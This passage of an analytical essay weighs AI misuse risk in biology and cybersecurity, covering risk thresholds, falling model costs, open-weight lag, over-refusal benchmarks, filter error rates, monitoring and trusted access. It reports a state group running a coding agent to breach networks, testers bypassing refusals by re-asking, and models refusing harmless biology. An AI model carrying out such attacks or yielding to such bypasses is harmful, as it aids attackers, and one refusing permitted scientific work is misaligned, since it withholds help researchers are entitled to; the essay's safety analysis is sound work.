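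These inputs are hard to estimate. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters, so there is little historical evidence for estimating *N* or *P*. Forecasts vary widely even for terrorism in general, where there are thousands of attacks to study. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), a comment published alongside Clauset and Woodard's paper, points out that their forecasts of another attack the size of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 range from 4% to 94%. The forecast depends on the statistical model and on how many attacks the forecaster expects.

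Researchers can fill the gaps with expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts how much AI changes each part of a risk model, given evidence such as benchmark scores. It then simulates many combinations of their answers to get a range for the total risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied part of this method to cybersecurity. Experts considered a criminal group that had a 25% chance of developing and deploying malware without AI, and estimated how that chance would rise as models solved harder test problems. These estimates make the assumptions visible, but they are still opinions about attacks the experts have not observed.

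Errors in *N*, *P* and *h* also multiply, so if each could be ten times too high or too low, their product could span a factor of a million. Anterola and colleagues produce an illustrative estimate for cyberattacks, starting from a rough figure of $500 billion in damage a year. For biology, they find the evidence too limited to support an estimate. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, which outsiders would struggle to disprove when honest estimates can vary so widely.

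Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This is sensible, but it can produce thresholds that nobody can test directly. Suppose the limit is 0.005 added successes a year, and trained individuals and expert teams add 0.0025 between them, as in the original figures. To stay within the limit, the model could raise the chance of success for each of the ten novices who try each year by at most 0.025 percentage points. If novices had no chance without the model, a trial would need about 12,000 people using it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total.

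## How quickly does an expert's result become available to ordinary users?

A result that takes a trained team and a large budget this year might take one person and a subscription in two years. If that always happened, today's worst case would predict tomorrow's typical use, and choosing between worst-case elicitation and a typical-use estimate would partly mean choosing which date to estimate risk for. An expert's result can spread in four ways: prices fall, people find better ways to use a model, agents take over work that used to require skill, and open-weight models catch up. There is good evidence that results spread quickly in hacking and other computer-based work, but much less evidence that they do in work that needs a laboratory.

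### Falling prices

The research group Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold drop is an extreme case, since the average rate would give about a 47-fold drop in 18 months.

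Suppose an attack takes $1,000,000 of work with AI models today, and its cost falls as fast as the cost of a benchmark score.

| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold after two years | $27,000 | $2,800 |
| 5-fold | $200,000 | $40,000 |

The second row reflects Roodman and Bye's finding that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. The third row uses the low end of an estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

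Epoch measured its rate on benchmarks rather than attacks. A benchmark question has a known answer, and nobody is trying to stop the model from finding it. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that open-ended work also involves retries, scaffolds, checking and human approval, and expected their cost to fall much more slowly.

The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of hacking tasks that an older closed model and a newer open one both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. That 2.5-fold fall is close to what the 13-fold yearly rate would give over four months. But DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier, a 45-fold fall. These comparisons use advertised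 prices. They also leave out any task that either model sometimes failed, so they probably provide little evidence about the hardest attacks.

Some real exploits are already fairly cheap to build. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, in a test, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This was easier than finding new flaws, because a published fix shows where the flaw is.

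### Techniques found after release

A model can become more useful to an attacker after testing ends. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that elicitation could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models and today's agents, and developers have built many of the techniques it covered into their products.

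GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how much a model can gain after release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said in August that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. AISI and NIST had both found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but about two months of extra work on the same base model seems to have produced gains equal to a month or two of progress at the frontier.

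Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have underestimated what people could do with its base model by August. Few attackers could have done the extra training themselves, but they didn't need to, because Z.ai published the improved weights. Scaffolds can spread the same way.

### Do agents replace the user's skill?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the person's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

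Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so it explained about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation.

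They conclude that orchestration, meaning how well an attacker sets up a model to carry out the successive stages of an attack, now separates higher-risk attackers from the rest. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic reported on in November 2025. The group got the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source hacking tools. The agent found weak points, stole credentials and moved through the victims' networks by itself, while people set the strategy and controlled the final theft of data.

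This evidence only partly supports the idea that expert results quickly reach everyone. Inside computer networks, less skilled people are using models to do work that once required expertise. But building a good scaffold may now require expertise of its own, and the group that did this best had state backing.

There is also less evidence for the finding about orchestration than for the finding about skill. Guru and colleagues could not count orchestration across the 832 accounts because they classified activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques that has no category for it. The best marker of high risk that they could count was using the model to move between machines inside a network, which only 54 accounts did.

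The accounts were also not a random sample of attackers. Anthropic had to detect them first, and the researchers then chose those with enough detail to analyse, so careful attackers may be missing. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. The risk score also includes potential damage, so its rise doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

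Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

The delay was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The smaller figure is more relevant here because it measures how long the ability took to become downloadable. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the delay may be longer if counted from when an expert inside a company first had the ability.

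The delay seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports Epoch's October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores used for the estimate come from only a few tests.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
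| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

By July 2026, the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the narrower gap has broadly held since then. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June. Anyone could download Kimi's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

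General ability is a poor guide to how soon a particular dangerous ability will spread. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure at release. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on hacking tests, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST found that GLM-5.2, by contrast, was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

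Developers of open models can try to slow the spread. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI's results suggest that the model still had a lot of hacking ability, though it might have had more without the removal. Refusals are an even weaker barrier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

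The largest open models need expensive hardware, but the best ones that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several general benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### What does not get cheaper as fast

If only the AI part of an attack gets cheaper, the other parts soon make up most of the cost. In an invented example, a group of hackers and a group trying to make a biological weapon each spend $1,000,000. The hackers spend $900,000 of it on AI, while the weapon makers spend $200,000 on AI and the rest on staff, equipment and materials. If AI costs fall 13-fold a year and nothing else changes, after two years the hackers' total drops to about $105,000, but the weapon makers still need about $801,000.

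Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced less than the digital parts. It adds that there will be strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks. Better models may also make serious laboratory mistakes less common. But a cheaper model doesn't supply a pathogen or make cells grow faster, and it may not help a badly run group such as Aum Shinrikyo.

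Even on computer-based tasks, people using a model may do much worse than the model does alone, as they did in the British medical trial. Lower prices alone would not close that gap. An agent that does the whole task might, because it leaves less for the user to get wrong.

Today's worst-case estimate is a fairly good forecast of what many people will be able to do with a computer within a year or so, but it doesn't reliably predict what most of them will do, or what they could achieve in a laboratory.

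### Headroom and retesting

A test result therefore needs a margin for techniques that people will find later. This margin should reflect how much those techniques will improve the tested model's performance. The 13-fold rate is the wrong basis for it because that rate measures how cheaply anyone can reach an old score, often with a newer model.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, combined headroom with retesting. It required a new full round of tests when a model had become notably more capable, meaning either that its effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) had increased fourfold or that six months' worth of new elicitation techniques had accumulated. The second condition could apply to a model already in use. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvement from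 new techniques directly.

How far below a threshold a model needs to score depends on when the developer can test it again. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and new techniques have raised similar models' scores by about 12 points every six months. The developer can expect a score of about 42% after six months and 54% after a year. If the developer hosts the model and retests it after six months, it can reasonably keep lighter safeguards until then. If it plans to release the weights, it should treat the model as over the threshold now.

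Six months may be too long to wait before retesting in cybersecurity, given how much Z.ai improved its model in about two months. A developer could also retest whenever someone publishes a much better scaffold or a new way to train a model for hacking.

Retesting is useful only if the developer still controls the model and can act on the result. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it could block some answers or switch to a weaker model for the dangerous subject. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model.

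But withdrawing one model doesn't make its abilities unavailable for long if an open model is about to match it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It estimated in July that defenders would have four to seven months to find and fix the flaws that the best closed models can exploit before attackers could download a model with similar abilities.

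## What does it cost to restrict a capability that few people can use?

Nearly everyone blocked by a safeguard designed for the worst case is harmless. Biologists and security specialists lose the most, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. People who would have used an open-weight model also lose out if a company withholds it. Developers have narrowed their filters to block fewer students and patients, but they have done much less for professional scientists, especially those outside the United States.

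### Who pays

When a classifier on one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models detects a restricted subject, the system usually passes the request to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at Fable 5's launch, because perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. An August 2026 update cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and schoolwork questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Anthropic accepts that biologists can't yet use Fable for professional research or drug development. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a filter can't easily distinguish such work from an attempt to make a poison.

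At first, students lost access to much more innocent material. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an anonymous tester, tried 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark on Fable 5. The filter blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered every question. Fifteen questions per subject is a very small sample, and Anthropic has since loosened the filter. But if the 85% cut in blocking applied evenly to questions like these, Fable would still block about one in seven high-school biology questions.

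Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar but milder pattern for security defenders. Users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filter than under Fable 5, partly because Fable is now allowed to look for software flaws. The filter still diverts penetration testing (in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems), exploit writing, and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Many defenders need those searches because they rely on software whose source code they have never seen. In its system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and that the filter will therefore still block some harmless uses.

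Smaller firms may find these interruptions harder to deal with because they are less likely to have a specialist who can take over when an automated job stops. In the anonymous test, a blocked question produced an error message instead of a weaker model's answer, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job.

Some researchers have complained publicly about restrictions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the Boston company American Wetware, who described using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily experience "of frustration". In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist warned that if every new model had Fable 5's launch safeguards, people could not ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and the search for new therapies might slow. These complaints describe how restrictions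 feel to some users, but they don't establish how common such experiences are.

### How often models refuse harmless biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of mistake, refusing too little and refusing too much. They work with SecureBio, the non-profit that also helped test gpt-oss. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, which the researchers sorted into three tiers:

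- 249 prompts on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse
- 149 on dual-use research, which models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, including questions close to a dangerous subject, which models should answer for everyone.

The first two tiers make up the "refuse" score and the third makes up the "permit" score. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and the last three rows of the table come from its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

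| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (best open-weight model) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |

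In the original test, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so Marshall and colleagues described excessive refusal as a problem in a minority of models. But the models with the strictest safeguards refuse many harmless prompts, and in October Opus 5.5 refused more of them than any model in the original test had. The wrong refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered near the boundary with dangerous subjects, so they are more likely to affect someone who studies vaccines than a student asking about photosynthesis.

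Opus 5.5's improvement in November is the best evidence that a developer can get a model to answer more harmless prompts without giving up much protection. In one week it went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to about 82, while its refuse score barely changed. Grok 4.7's October scores also suggest that a model can refuse most hazardous prompts and still answer nearly all the harmless ones. Whether Grok's 88.5% refuse score is good enough depends on which hazardous prompts it didn't refuse.

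A model with a high refuse score can also have a serious gap in what it refuses. The four most cautious models in the original test were too strict about some harmless questions, yet they answered up to 83% of the prompts on one high-risk topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. The scores don't measure whether an answer was accurate or useful, and the researchers did not try jailbreaks. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask 149 of the 398 prompts behind the refuse score, so some refusals that raise the score are losses for a virologist.

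Longer research tasks produce more refusals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks that hid a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and only 1–62% of the hazardous ones. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. In one hazardous task, the agent was asked how to produce an unnamed protein that was in fact a toxin.

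That comparison makes the filters look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers hid the hazards in attached files, and they don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe. Boyle also co-wrote the paper. But combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the filters were mostly reacting to wording. If so, they hinder honest scientists who name what they work on more than attackers who don't.

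Filters can also hinder biosecurity work. In tests for *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposed system for screening genetic designs, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of benign ones. Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%. Because Opus 4.8 refused toxins much more often than benign sequences, a screening company could treat its refusal as a warning, but would learn less from a refusal by Sonnet 5. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence and let every toxin through.

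### A rare threat and a small error rate

When malicious requests are rare enough, even a very accurate filter flags mostly legitimate ones. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (These numbers and the dollar figures below are invented.) On average, the filter stops 9.5 malicious requests and flags about 500,000 legitimate ones, or about 53,000 for each malicious request it stops.

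The filter may still be worth its cost. Suppose each malicious request that got through would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Stopping one such request then prevents $1 million of damage on average. If a wrong flag costs the user $1, because a slightly weaker model answers instead, the filter costs about $53,000 per malicious request stopped, far less than the damage it prevents. If a wrong flag costs $20, because a scientist loses part of an afternoon, the filter costs about $1.05 million per malicious request stopped, slightly more than the damage it prevents.

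The average is misleading when a developer is deciding how wide to make the filter. Suppose a wider version catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones. It stops 0.4 more malicious requests than the narrower one and flags 1.5 million more legitimate ones, or 3.75 million for each extra malicious request stopped. Even at $1 per wrong flag, widening the filter costs nearly four times what it gains, although the wide filter still looks worthwhile compared with having none.

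The calculation also overstates the filter's benefit in one respect, because blocking a request doesn't necessarily stop the person. If all ten malicious requests come from one attacker who needs only one answer, and the filter judges each request independently, that attacker has a 40% chance of getting it. The attacker might also put the same question to an open-weight model. But even a leaky filter would seriously hinder someone who needs a long series of good answers.

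Published error rates for weapons classifiers are similar to the example's or lower. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their filter raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The company's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives a refusal rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the example would have 50,000 wrong flags instead of 500,000.

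These averages are compatible with the biologists' complaints because wrong flags don't fall evenly on all users. If 1% of the 100 million requests concern biology and all the wrong flags fall on them, the filter blocks half of all legitimate biology requests but only one request in 200 overall. A company that reports only the overall rate could therefore make its filter look precise even though the model has become far less useful to biologists. It should also report the rate for each affected field.

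Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that critics compare the filters with the wrong alternative. Without them, he thinks, Anthropic would not have offered the stronger model to the public, and users would get the weaker model, Opus, all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This answers most users well, but it works less well for molecular biologists, who get the weaker model for nearly all of their work and so gain little from the release. The argument also holds only if Anthropic could not have launched with a narrower filter, and the August update suggests that building one would have taken only some weeks more.

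### Withholding open weights

A company that withholds a model's weights creates different problems, which a weaker closed model doesn't solve. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside service, and a researcher may need to examine the model's internal workings. A small firm may want to retrain a model for its own trade without depending on a supplier that can change the price or the rules.

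Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known case for release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models, web search and other existing technology. They also argued that assessments should consider existing defences and how easily society could strengthen them. They examined studies of several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and hacking, and found that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

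That was a fair description of the evidence in early 2024. Later trials found large gains on written biology tasks, and today's open models are far more capable, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest. The method has stayed more relevant, and OpenAI used it to compare gpt-oss with rival open models before releasing the weights. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and leaves society fragile, and that governments should strengthen defences against misuse instead.

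BioTIER provides some support for this position. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are free. A developer deciding whether to release weights could likewise argue that withholding them would add little security if such models are already available.

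This goes too far, because an answer from an older model may be wrong, and a restriction still protects whatever only the newest models can do. But the protection is temporary, so the benefit of withholding a model is the harm it prevents before someone else releases an equivalent. In the earlier invented example, a model added 0.0035 successful attacks a year. Withholding it for four months would prevent about 0.0012 attacks. If each attack does $10 billion of damage, withholding the model is worth about $12 million, and the weights might easily be worth more than that to hospitals, researchers and firms. If an attack could start a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, withholding is worth about $12 billion.

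The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that nobody can recall released weights, whereas a developer that waits can still release them later. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will discover a dangerous use, it can treat that risk as manageable for a hosted model because it can tighten the filters overnight. Before releasing open weights, it has to weigh a 5% chance of the full harm.

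This reply is right, but it is a better argument for delaying a model's release than for withholding the model permanently. Once several open models can do the same things, withholding another one protects very little. The developer of the most capable open model can't justify its release this way, because that release raises the level of capability that is openly available.

### Narrower filters and staged release

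The remedy with the fewest drawbacks is to make filters more precise. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 by rewriting the rules for what its classifier should block, asking experts to comment on them, and retraining the classifier. The company still deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless as a safety margin, so even a narrower filter excludes people who work near the boundary.

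Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, which already included the 85% cut, yet in late October Opus 5.5 still refused almost two-thirds of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Both figures can be right because BioTIER has many more questions near the boundary than everyday traffic does. A filter can improve greatly for people with ordinary health questions and remain very restrictive for anyone who studies pathogens.

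A model might also make finer distinctions than a separate filter. LatchBio reports that in its tests, xAI's Grok 4.6 detected malicious intent effectively and did not wrongly refuse any benign task. Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself after it had considered the task, whereas other models relied mostly on outside filters. This is promising, but Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark disguises its hazards without using jailbreaks, so good results on it don't show how the model would respond to an attacker who has a jailbreak.

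Staged release means starting with tight restrictions, or a small group of users, and relaxing them as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's filters, and OpenAI similarly started GPT-5.6 Sol with conservative safeguards. Most users then get the new model sooner than if the company had waited for a perfect filter, but users in restricted fields have to wait, and may have to again with each new model. Opus 5.5's results show that developers can later relax restrictions and that doing so can help. They don't show that staged release catches dangers the developer missed. Evidence for that would be a case in which early use revealed a problem and the company responded before wider release.

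Companies can also loosen safeguards without meaning to, or without telling anyone. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month, while its permit score rose only slightly. Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's refuse score fell by 15 points between May and July, with almost no change in how many harmless prompts it answered. On these prompts, that loosening brought little visible benefit to legitimate users. Outside tests need to continue after launch to catch such changes.

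### Monitoring

A company can answer more borderline requests if it can detect a dangerous pattern afterwards and close the account. This works well against projects that take weeks, as most serious biological work would, because fifty requests together may look dangerous even if each one looks harmless. It is much less useful if a single answer is enough to cause harm.

David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds Anthropic's September threat report encouraging. In the non-profit's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he points out that Anthropic detected and disrupted every attempt it described and used what it learned to improve its defences. This is evidence that monitoring can catch skilled users, though the published cases leave out any that Anthropic missed.

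Monitoring reduces users' privacy and takes a lot of labour. In the base-rate example, spending five minutes on each of the 500,000 flagged requests would take staff about 42,000 hours, which is a week's work for more than a thousand people. A second automated filter that cleared 98% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the malicious requests would leave about 10,000 flags, including nine malicious requests, which 21 people could review in a week.

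Customers with strict confidentiality rules may be unable to accept any monitoring. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This could give hospitals and law firms access to the strongest models. The system is weaker when the customer is itself the attacker, because the reviewers would be the attacker's colleagues.

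### Trusted access

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for checking who is asking. The same question can be harmless from a vaccine researcher and harmful from a terrorist, so no filter that sees only the text can get both cases right.

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 through two trusted access programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards in the member's own field. In September 2026 only a set of American organisations had access, and the life sciences programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had just enrolled its first participants. A separate discounted plan for scientists is open to laboratory heads at academic and nonprofit institutions, but Anthropic still limits the plan's biology and chemistry users to Opus-class models.

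OpenAI has a comparable programme for cybersecurity. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and then applying to Anthropic's.

Restrictions are most likely to exclude people without a well-known institution behind them, such as students, independent researchers, new companies and scientists in poorer countries. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, objects that ordinary academics outside major research centres, including in Brazil, could receive blanket refusals while selected institutions get full access. Many of these people work on diseases that rich countries rarely study. A developer could reduce the problem by letting universities vouch for their staff, or by verifying individual projects instead of an employer's reputation.

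There is much less evidence that vetting keeps attackers out. The five biological cases in Anthropic's threat report involved working scientists, who might pass a simple credential check. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that safe access will require "account and institutional signals", and its admission that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls". Limiting a programme to American organisations excludes many of those researchers, but also nearly all the world's other scientists. Vetting also might not have stopped Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher.

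Imperfect vetting can still be worthwhile, because it concentrates attention on far fewer people. Suppose 5,000 professional biologists account for 300,000 of the 500,000 wrong flags in the example, and each wrong flag costs $20. Vetting them at $200 each costs $1 million and saves them $6 million, even if the company rechecks nobody. The remaining $5 million could pay for close monitoring of those 5,000 accounts, which would be a better defence against another Ivins than the initial check.
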